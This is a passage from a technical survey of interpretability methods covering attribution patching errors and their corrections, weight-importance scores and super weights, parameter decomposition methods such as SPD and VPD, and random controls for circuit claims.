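Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching on three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand. On two of the tasks, it recovered the circuit better than ACDC, a much slower algorithm that patches connections one at a time. Its estimates of the effects were still inaccurate. In a small model that completes documentation for Python code, they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (*R*² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take to mean that the estimates overstate effects about twofold.

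The factor of two is less certain than the weak correlation. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27 ≈ 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02, which means the estimates and exact effects vary by almost the same amount. Noisy estimates of the right typical size would produce the same slope. But Syed and colleagues show that the largest outliers were real overestimates. As they gradually moved those activations towards their corrupted values, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, as min(*a*, 1) does when *a* rises from 0 to 2.

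Accuracy also depends on what the researcher patches. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, report these median errors for Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters:

| What the patch replaced | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4.1% |
| Neuron, after its nonlinear function | 4.3% |
| Neuron, before its nonlinear function | 35.2% |
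| Residual stream | 45.4% |

Patching a small component changes the network less, so a straight line approximates the effect better. Patching a neuron after its nonlinear function also avoids having to approximate that function. Kramár and colleagues likewise expect the method to work better for heads and neurons than for whole layers.

A method that works in one model may fail in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient-based estimates with exact patching in two models that control robots. In one, π0.5, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.10. For changes to the direction named in an instruction, the estimated effect was the most positive of any type of change, but the actual effect was negative.

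### Effects that the gradient misses

Checking the largest estimates by exact patching reveals any that are too high, but it misses components whose estimates are far too low. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrated on these false negatives. They studied Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two main causes.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each available position, the key. If nearly all the weight is on one token, a slight change in the query makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the whole query may still shift the weight to another token. The remedy is to recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the later steps. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute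 than two extra runs of the model.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components. Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is +0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Such near-cancellations are more likely when later components compensate for changes in earlier ones.

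To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries part of the indirect effect disrupts the cancellation. Of the three worst false negatives that this fixed, two were neurons whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if cancellation caused the errors. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause.

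The two remedies together make up AtP\*. Each remedy reduced false negatives, and AtP\* found the most important components with less computation than any method that did not use gradients. The second remedy helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts.

They also check for important components that the estimates missed. They set aside the components with the highest estimates and patch random subsets of the rest. If an important component remains, subsets that contain it should have a different average effect from subsets that do not. A statistical test uses this comparison to put an upper limit on the largest missed effect, at a chosen level of confidence. The test works best if the effect of patching several components together is roughly the sum of their individual effects.

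### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang analysed the error itself. With δ = *a*′ − *a*, they write it as

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀ*H*δ + Φ.

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *M* (the Hessian), which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The remainder Φ is at most *L*‖δ‖³/6, where *L* is an upper bound on how fast *H* changes between the original and new activations. For example, if *M* = *a*² and *a* rises from 1 to 1.5, the gradient is 2 and the estimated change is 2 × 0.5 = 1, but the true change is 1.25. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25, which equals the error.

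Their reliability score compares this term with the estimate:

*R̃* = |δᵀ*H*δ| / (2|Δ̂|).

A score near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. One head in GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest exact effect on indirect object identification, 0.765, but its estimated effect was 0.174, which ranked 27th. The second-order term was 0.230, so *R̃* was 1.32. Adding the term raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head to 12th.

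The score detects most badly wrong estimates but also gives many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but 64% of the estimates it flagged were not wrong by that much.

Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from the patched neuron's nonlinear function, which would be easy to correct for. The curvature of the whole network differed from the neuron's own by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

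Their correction therefore adds ½ δᵀ*H*δ for the whole network. A second backward pass gives *H*δ without computing the full matrix, so the procedure takes about three times as long as attribution patching. One correction can overshoot when δ is large, so Zhang and Wang then divide the patch into *K* smaller steps, which reduces the upper bound on the remainder by a factor of *K*². In the min(*a*, 1) example, a single correction doesn't change the estimate because the second derivative at 2 is also zero. With five steps, the method evaluates the gradient at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The gradient is 0 at the first three points and 1 at the last two, so the estimate is −0.8, close to the true effect of −1.

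The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
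| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well in the first two rows, but large errors remain in the others, and some of that error may not come from the approximation. Integrating the gradient along one head's path should give its exact effect if the steps are small enough. But in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. The estimates and the exact measurements may therefore differ in some way that adding steps would not fix.

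Other researchers change the gradient instead of adding a second-order term. *RelP* (2025), for example, replaces it with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes shares of the output backwards from layer to layer.

Zhang and Wang present their correction as the only one of its kind practical for models with 8 billion parameters or more, because integrating gradients for each head separately would take about 25 days on one processor per task. Exact patching is a more relevant comparison because it needs only one forward run per head, while integration with ten steps needs ten forward and ten backward passes. The correction takes little compute only if a single product *H*δ is used for all components at once, but then each component's term also includes its interactions with all the others.

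### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Four months later, the same two researchers and a colleague published a simpler approach. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observe that on a single prompt, the errors for many neurons tend to have the same sign. A small sample can therefore reveal an error that most of them share. Their method, GUIDED-AP, uses 256 exact measurements per layer:

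1. It patches 64 neurons, chosen to represent small and large estimates equally.
2. It takes the median difference between their exact and estimated effects, and adds it to the estimate of every neuron that it does not measure.
3. It spends the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates, and replaces those estimates with the exact effects.

In Gemma-2-9B, the remaining error was 17–26% lower than when the same computing time was used only to check the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When the median came from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

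They also timed the alternatives. These figures are for indirect objects in Gemma-2-9B, and the error is expressed as a share of the total size of all effects in a layer.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons, one step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
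| Second-order correction of 256 neurons, four steps | 1.31% | 131.5 |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons in four steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly. This weakens the earlier case for second-order corrections, at least for single neurons, where uncorrected estimates were already within 2%. In a separate test on attention heads, one product *H*δ took about as much compute as 15 exact measurements.

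GUIDED-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts. With 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, it reduced the error in average effects on new factual prompts by 75–79% in two models. On indirect-object prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%, probably because it had measured each head mainly on prompts where the head's estimate was large, and the errors on those prompts were not typical.

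### Which intervention the gradient estimates

A gradient estimate may be accurate for one intervention and almost useless for another. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows this in flyvis, a model of fruit fly motion vision whose wiring follows a map of the fly's brain. The model has 604 classes of connection, each linking one type of cell to another, which is few enough to intervene on every class separately and compare each exact effect with its estimate.

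Dhawan either set a connection's signal to zero or replaced it with its average over other films, which removes only its deviation from that average. If the signal is 5.1 on the test film and 5.0 on average, and the gradient is 1, the gradient estimate is that zeroing the signal should change the output by about 5.1, while replacing it with the average should change it by only 0.1.

Estimates designed for replacement with the average had a Spearman correlation of 0.872 with the exact effects of that intervention, averaged over ten trained versions of the model and two behaviours. Estimates designed for zeroing had a correlation of only 0.126 with the same effects, although their correlations with the effects of zeroing were about 0.9.

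The mismatch worsened the shortlist much less. The AUROC for identifying the 20 most important connections was 0.970 with matching estimates and 0.933 with mismatched ones. But even with matching estimates, the estimated top 20 contained only about 13 of the true top 20, and the estimated top 40 still missed 18% of them. A shortlist should therefore be considerably longer than the number of components one hopes to find.

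Integrated gradients did worse than the single gradient here, with correlations of 0.565 and 0.385 for the two behaviours. Dhawan's version weakened all 604 connections together, whereas the exact measurements came from replacing one at a time. Averaging gradients along a path improves an estimate only if the path leads to the intervention whose effect is being estimated.

### From a shortlist to a confirmed effect

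Gradients are therefore best for choosing which components to test. Kramár and colleagues recommend running the actual patches on components in order of their estimated effects, then using random subsets to look for any that were missed. Syed and colleagues obtained better circuits by running ACDC on the connections their estimates had kept. A researcher who reports estimates without such tests should at least state the replacement value they assume and the direction of the patch.

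Confirming an estimate establishes only the effect of one intervention, and the result has all the limits of that intervention. A perfect estimate of zeroing would have ranked Yavuz's 12 nearly constant neurons as highly as zeroing itself did. In the network that outputs A OR B, a perfect estimate for either node would be zero. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an exact patching effect includes interactions, because it depends on the states of other components. In the indirect object circuit, these interactions hid some components and inflated the apparent importance of others.

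The exact effects of single components also don't identify a set that works on its own. Dhawan ranked the 604 connections in flyvis by their exact effects, kept the top ones and set the rest to zero. He had to keep a median of 320 connections to reproduce the model's behaviour on six of eight test films.

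## Measuring the importance of parameters

Researchers can also delete weights instead of patching or ablating activations, which removes a connection for every input. Engineers deleted weights to save memory and computing time long before researchers did so to interpret networks. This practice, called pruning, requires a score for how much deleting each weight would hurt the network's performance.

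### Scores for pruning

The simplest score is a weight's magnitude, |*w*|, which does not account for the size of the input the weight multiplies. A weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually 100 contributes 10, while a weight of 2 on an input that is usually 0.01 contributes 0.02.

Optimal Brain Damage, a method that LeCun, Denker and Solla presented in 1989, estimates the damage from deletion instead. If *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, a small change δ in the weights changes the loss by about

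gradient · δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ.

At the end of training the gradient should be close to zero, so the first term drops out. The method also ignores interactions between weights, which are the off-diagonal entries of *H*. Deleting weight *i* means setting δᵢ = −*w*ᵢ, which gives the score

*s*ᵢ = ½ *H*ᵢᵢ *w*ᵢ².

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature *H*ᵢᵢ of 400 scores 2, and a weight of 1 with a curvature of 1 scores 0.5. Deleting the smaller weight should therefore increase the loss four times as much as deleting the larger one.

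Other methods replace the curvature with the Fisher information,

*F*ᵢᵢ = E[ (∂ log *p*(*y*|*x*) / ∂*w*ᵢ)² ],

averaged over inputs *x* and over outputs *y* drawn from the model's own predictions. It measures how sensitive the predictions are to the weight, and needs only first derivatives. For small changes, the KL divergence from the original predictions is about ½ δᵀ*F*δ, so ½ *F*ᵢᵢ *w*ᵢ² estimates the ablation gap that deleting the weight would cause.

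Deleting a weight is often a large change. Suppose a model has one weight, *w* = 10, and gives "yes" the probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ʷ), or 0.99995. The Fisher information is *p*(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.000045, and the score is 0.0023. Deleting the weight lowers the probability to ½, a divergence of 0.69, which is about 300 times the score. The probability is so close to 1 that slight changes to the weight hardly affect it, so the score misses most of the effect of deletion, much as attribution patching misses the effect of a saturated attention head.

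Magnitude is usually the worst guide to a weight's importance in language models. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared magnitude pruning with SparseGPT, which uses second-order information, and Wanda, which multiplies each weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input. The paper measured perplexity, which is *k* for a model that spreads its probability evenly over *k* tokens. Magnitude pruning routinely gave the highest perplexity, while the other two methods kept perplexity close to the original for most models. Exceptions included Falcon 7B, whose perplexity rose from 19.9 to 85.7 with Wanda.

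### A single weight that a model cannot lose

In an extreme case, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found one weight among the billions in Llama-7B whose deletion leaves the model writing gibberish (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*). For comparison, they deleted 7,000 other weights with the largest magnitudes, some larger than this "super weight".

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
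|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the 7,000 other weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the super weight, but with its large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight is in the output matrix of an early MLP layer, where it multiplies an activation that is already large. The product is an enormous value in one coordinate of the residual stream, and this value keeps the same size and position through the later layers, whatever the prompt. Researchers can find such weights by running the model once and looking for a spike in both the input and the output of one of these matrices. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three, and Phi-3-mini had six.

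Deleting the weight shrinks the enormous activation by 75%. To test whether this explains the damage, Yu and colleagues restored the activation with the weight still deleted (last row of the table). They conclude that this recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. The true share may be lower, because on two of the seven tasks the reported accuracy after restoration equals the intact model's to two decimal places, which is odd for a model whose perplexity is still 721. Measured by the logarithm of perplexity, restoration undoes only about a tenth of the damage.

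None of this shows what the weight does. Yu and colleagues found that deleting it makes very common tokens more probable, with "the" rising about twofold, a full stop fivefold and a comma tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81%. Without the weight, the most probable next token is "the", at 9%. They conclude that super weights suppress such tokens, but this inference has the same flaw as the one in Gregory's example of the howling radio. A model that has lost most of its information about the text would probably predict tokens that are common in any text, whatever the deleted weight used to do.

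The enormous activations themselves provide a better clue. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that setting a few of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B made the perplexity infinite, while fixing them at their average values did almost no harm. The model therefore depends completely on these activations, but they act as constants and carry no information about the current text. The 12 neurons that Yavuz studied also act as constants, though on a far smaller scale.

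Two papers from 2026 trace where that constant goes. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a few early MLP layers produce a huge value, or spike, at tokens that match a particular direction. The rescaling step before each attention layer then turns all such tokens into nearly the same vector, and some heads direct much of their attention there, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* tested part of this account in LLaMA-3.2-1B by varying one coordinate of the first token's vector as it enters the MLP layer that creates the spike. With that coordinate at −2.5 or above, the first token received about 89% of all attention in the next layer. At −7.5 or below, the spike disappeared and the share fell to about 46%. The spike thus accounts for a large part of the sink, but some other mechanism must keep nearly half of the attention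 on the first token.

### Which large weights are super weights

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) deleted the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.6 to 42,024. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, since a badly damaged model can still rank four given answers. Deleting the two largest weights in the MLP output matrices of five other models had no measurable effect.

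They take this as evidence that not all language models have super weights, but it is stronger evidence that magnitude is the wrong way to find them. One of the five unaffected models, LLaMA-3.2-1B, does have massive activations, so a search for activation spikes might have led to different weights.

In the same paper, Subramanian and colleagues found that training only the most important weights can be a poor way to adapt a model. They trained OLMo-1B on science questions while changing only the top-ranked weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and accuracy dropped from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Changing 4,096 random weights in the same matrices raised it to 64%, though they ran this control only once. They suggest that the rest of the network relies on the important weights having their present values, so changing them alone causes a disruption that the other weights cannot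 adjust to.

Importance may also be highly concentrated in components larger than a single weight. Mixture-of-experts models run only a few of their many subnetworks ("experts") for each token, and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are crucial.

### Splitting weights into simpler parts

A single weight is a poor unit to study for most purposes, because a computation can involve thousands of weights and each weight can contribute to many computations. A pruning score also averages over inputs, so it doesn't identify which weights matter for the sentence about Mary and John. Parameter decomposition addresses both problems by writing a network's weights as a sum of parts and identifying which parts the network needs for each input.

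*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD is meant to split a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, so that only a few are needed for any one input. It scores the parts with gradients, keeps the *k* highest-scoring ones for each input, and trains the parts so that those *k* alone reproduce the network's output.

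APD worked on toy networks but had serious drawbacks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) was an attempt to remove them. Each part in APD was as large as the whole network, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the memory. The researcher also had to choose *k* in advance, and a wrong choice produced wrong parts. Finally, gradient scores can misjudge what happens when a part is missing, as attribution patching shows.

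Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into matrices of the simplest kind:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *u*_C*v*_Cᵀ.

Each term is a rank-one matrix *uv*ᵀ, called a subcomponent. It reads the activations *h* along the direction *v* and writes along the direction *u*, because (*uv*ᵀ)*h* = (*v*·*h*)*u*. With *v* = (0, 3), *u* = (1, 2) and *h* = (5, 1), *v*·*h* is 3 and the output is (3, 6). The original matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for computations that overlap in superposition.

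### Causal importance as resistance to removal

SPD gives every subcomponent a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 on every input. The number states how far the subcomponent resists removal. The experimenter multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1, and adds the results up to form a new weight matrix. At *g* = 1 the mask is always 1, so the subcomponent stays intact. At *g* = 0 the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and at *g* = 0.3 it can be anything from 0.3 to 1. The network should give nearly the same output for every permitted choice of masks.

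Nobody can measure these importances directly, because that would require testing infinitely many combinations of masks. So a second network learns to predict them from the activations. It trains together with the subcomponents, under a penalty on the sum of |*g*|*ᵖ* for some positive *p*. Without that penalty, it could output 1 for every *g* and satisfy the condition trivially.

On toy networks with known mechanisms, SPD recovered the right parts more accurately than APD did. One network compresses five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. SPD used five of its 20 available subcomponents, one per input feature, and each matched the corresponding column of the weight matrix almost exactly in direction and length. APD's parts were about 10% too short.

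In a second network, 50 neurons compute 100 functions. SPD found 100 subcomponents in the input matrix, one per function, but treated the output matrix as one block in which nearly everything matters on every input. APD had split the output matrix into about 100 parts, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute to a bad choice of *k*. SPD also split it into too many parts when the penalty on *g* was too strong, and counted too many subcomponents as important when the penalty was weak.

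### Why every combination must be removable

A less demanding test would remove all the unimportant subcomponents together and check that the output stays the same. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to the score of the predicted token and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both could have an importance of 0 under this test, even though removing either one alone shifts the score by 5. With masks, the pair contributes 5*m*₁ − 5*m*₂ to the score. If both importances are 0, this contribution can be anything from −5 to 5. If both are 0.9, it stays within 0.5 of zero. It is always zero only if both are 1, so both subcomponents count as important.

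*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) gives a more worrying example of what the weaker test would accept. One could invent a separate part for each text in the training data, chosen so that this part alone produces the network's output on that text. Each part would count as important only on its own text, and one final part would make the total equal the original weights. Removing everything unimportant would then give a perfect match on every text, but the parts would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. If the unimportant parts may also stay, wholly or partly, they interfere with each other and the match breaks down.

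The stricter rule also lets us combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of subcomponents is enough for one text and another set is enough for another text, the network should handle both texts with the two sets together, because the rule allows extra subcomponents alongside each set.

The rule treats duplicates differently from cancelling pairs. Suppose a network outputs A OR B, and both nodes are on. If A has an importance of 1, the output stays the same whatever happens to B, so B can have an importance of 0. The reverse assignment works equally well, and giving both an importance of 1 incurs a larger penalty. Training should therefore give only one of them an importance of 1, with no principled reason for which one. An importance of 0 may mean only that another subcomponent already does the same thing.

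### Random and adversarial masks

SPD draws its masks at random, so it tests typical removals but can miss the worst ones. For example, suppose a model has 1,000 unimportant subcomponents, half of which each add 0.1 to a score while the other half each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically change the score by about 0.9, but removing exactly the 500 positive subcomponents lowers it by 50.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that language models decomposed with random masks alone did have such weaknesses. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds a search for harmful masks. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the values of *r* in the direction that increases the error, within the permitted range, while training adjusts the subcomponents and importances to reduce it. VPD combines five losses:

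| Loss | What it measures | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder | Squared difference between each original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents | The parts add up to the original weights |
| Importance | Sum of \|*g*\|*ᵖ* over subcomponents and token positions | Few parts count as important on any input |
| Frequency | The same sum, with extra weight on parts that are important often | Each part does one job |
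| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original predictions under random masks | The output survives typical removals |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same divergence under the most harmful masks the optimiser finds | The output survives systematically chosen removals |

Any remainder always has an importance of 0, so the model has to work with or without it. The frequency loss is needed because one rank-one matrix can sometimes serve two unrelated computations that never occur together. If *n* is the number of positions where a subcomponent has an importance of 1, its frequency loss is proportional to *n* log₂(1 + *n*). This expression is 666 for one subcomponent that matters at 100 positions, but totals only 567 for two that matter at 50 positions each. The importance loss is the same in both cases, so it alone wouldn't favor separating the two computations.

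### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on varied text. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 had an importance above 0 at each token position.

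They then measured how well the model predicts text when it runs on masked weights without the remainder. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with *g* above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
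| Only those with *g* above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its *g* | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with *g* above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with *g* above 0 raises the loss by 0.23, which makes perplexity 26% higher. If the importances were exactly right, those subcomponents would be enough to match the original. Random masks do less harm because they leave about half of each "unimportant" subcomponent in place on average, so these subcomponents must contribute something. The same gap looks larger in the last column because later training takes a lot of compute for small gains.

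The worst-case results are much weaker. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model's predictions as the optimiser takes more steps to find harmful masks.

| Optimisation steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So with enough searching, one can make predictions far worse than a uniform guess by removing only subcomponents that VPD rates as unimportant.

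### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should have to withstand every possible removal. When a network holds more circuits than it has neurons, the inactive circuits add a little noise to each computation. This noise normally cancels, but an optimiser can stop it cancelling by removing all the circuits that push one way, as in the example with 1,000 subcomponents. If a decomposition had to withstand even that, every inactive circuit would count as important, and the description would no longer be short.

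Their second reason is practical. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove one set of subcomponents and use the edited model on many texts. That set is unlikely to match the noise on any particular text, and if it did, the model would perform worse only on that text. They would settle for robustness against the removals people might perform, but they admit they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness that requires.

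The argument about noise is convincing for masks tailored to a single text. It explains less of the divergence of 40.2, because the optimiser in that test had to use the same values of *r* for all 128 texts in a batch, which was meant to prevent such tailoring. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much more robustness is possible.

The strength of the test also changes the explanation of individual predictions. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for this one prediction. When they required only that the important subcomponents suffice for the prediction, six remained, and these gave "her" a probability of 0.895. The six formed two tidy pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and one detecting a verb that a pronoun often follows. But adversarial masks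 on everything outside the six reduced the probability below 0.0005. When they trained the importances against random and adversarial masks, 150 subcomponents remained, and the probability under adversarial masks was 0.443.

The settings explain only part of the difference between 6 and 150. The penalty on importance was about eleven times stronger in the search that found six, but a large gap also appeared in a second example, closing an angle bracket, where the penalties were equal. There, the search without adversarial masks kept 14 subcomponents, and a search with them kept 162 for a closely related prediction. Neither kind of search gives a definitive size for the mechanism. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" when nothing else is running, but they don't include whatever normally keeps other pathways from producing a different word.

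### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders, the sparse replacements for MLPs used in attribution graphs, are another way to describe the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and compared how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts. The loss rose less with VPD than with either single-layer or cross-layer transcoders under three ways of counting parts. The comparison gave VPD an advantage, because VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's output.

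When all the methods were trained on the final output, the advantage disappeared, but VPD showed a different one. A transcoder can read either the original model's activations or activations that earlier transcoders have already altered. Transcoders trained and tested on original activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. When the same kind of transcoder was tested on altered activations, it raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD's figure hardly changed. The transcoders had apparently learned to work with one kind of input instead of reproducing what each MLP does. However, VPD had the benefit of training under many different masks, and the experiment did not include transcoders trained on a similar mixture.

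VPD also avoids feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one general feature into many narrow ones. When the number of available subcomponents was varied from half to four times the original, the number VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by that test's measure. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

However, VPD was less consistent between runs than single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with a different random seed and matched each vector to its nearest counterpart in the other run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for VPD's read and write directions and 0.81 for the transcoders. For whole VPD subcomponents it was 0.28. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a claim that a subcomponent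 is important applies only to one decomposition, and a second run might divide the same computation differently.

### Editing the model by hand

Subcomponents are parts of the model's weights, so a researcher can edit the model by changing one. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They kept its read direction *v* and replaced its write direction *u* with one that raises the logit of the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

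For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained the same matrix with LoRA, a standard method that learns a small low-rank change from examples. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the neighbouring tokens less than the manual edit but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, it had fewer side effects than the manual edit by both measures. They describe the result as a proof of concept and say they picked a task for which the model had subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

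The edit is good evidence of when the subcomponent is active, since the new behaviour appeared mostly where it was expected. It is much weaker evidence of what the subcomponent originally did there, because the edit discarded the old write direction, and any unit active at the start of emoticons would produce "o" if edited to write "o".

### Importance, activity and operation

VPD also gives each subcomponent an activation, ‖*u*‖(*v*·*h*), which measures how strongly the current activations engage the subcomponent within its own layer. A subcomponent can have a large activation and an importance of 0 if later layers suppress its output or don't use it. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this to be common, because directions that overlap in superposition partly activate each other. Unlike activation, which can be computed locally from *u*, *v* and *h*, importance depends on the rest of the network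 and is a learned prediction that can be wrong.

A parameter can be very important and still have a very generic function. In the angle bracket example, removing one subcomponent of the last attention layer's output matrix essentially destroyed the prediction. Removing all the other subcomponents of that matrix that the explanation included lowered the probability of the bracket only from 0.547 to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think the essential subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations that later parts of the network receive, which would make it similar to the super weight rather than specific to brackets.

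Finding out what a subcomponent does takes evidence beyond its importance. In the second attention layer, one query subcomponent is important at 96.7% of positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8%, but this would also be consistent with a constant bias. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated from the weights how much the pair raises the attention between two tokens at each distance. The effect was strongest for tokens close together and weak or negative for distant ones, and it appeared in several heads. This suggests that the pair directs attention to recent tokens, and that the computation is spread over heads that researchers would normally ablate one at a time.

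## Controls for chance, specificity and rival circuits

Removing any ten components from a language model will probably harm most of what it does. To interpret the harm from removing a circuit, a researcher has to compare it with the harm from removing other components. Even if removing the circuit does more harm, the circuit may matter equally for every task, or many other circuits may pass the same comparison.

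### Matched random controls

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani define the necessity of a circuit *S* for a task as

necessity = [ acc(without *R*) − acc(without *S*) ] / acc(intact model),

where acc is accuracy on the task. *R* is a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads and of MLP layers as *S*. Suppose the intact model is right 80% of the time, and its accuracy falls to 60% without *R* and to 20% without *S*. The necessity is then (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5. Without the control, one would report a drop of 60 points, although removing random components already costs 20.

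The control has to match the circuit in component type as well as size. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers are about 4% of the components but make up to 41% of a circuit. A set chosen at random regardless of type would consist almost entirely of attention heads, and removing a few heads usually does less harm than removing whole MLP layers.

A control may also differ from the selected components in a way that nobody considered. For example, the random neurons in Yavuz's comparison probably lacked the large constant activations of the 12 neurons he had selected.

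### The specificity gap

Random controls can't distinguish a circuit for addition from a set of components that every task needs. For that, Li and Subramani remove the circuits of other tasks. If Δ(*A*, *B*) is the drop in accuracy on task *A* after removing the circuit for task *B*, then

specificity gap = Δ(*A*, *A*) − average of Δ(*A*, *B*) over all other tasks *B*.

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 50 points, and removing other tasks' circuits lowers it by 48 on average, the gap is 2 points.

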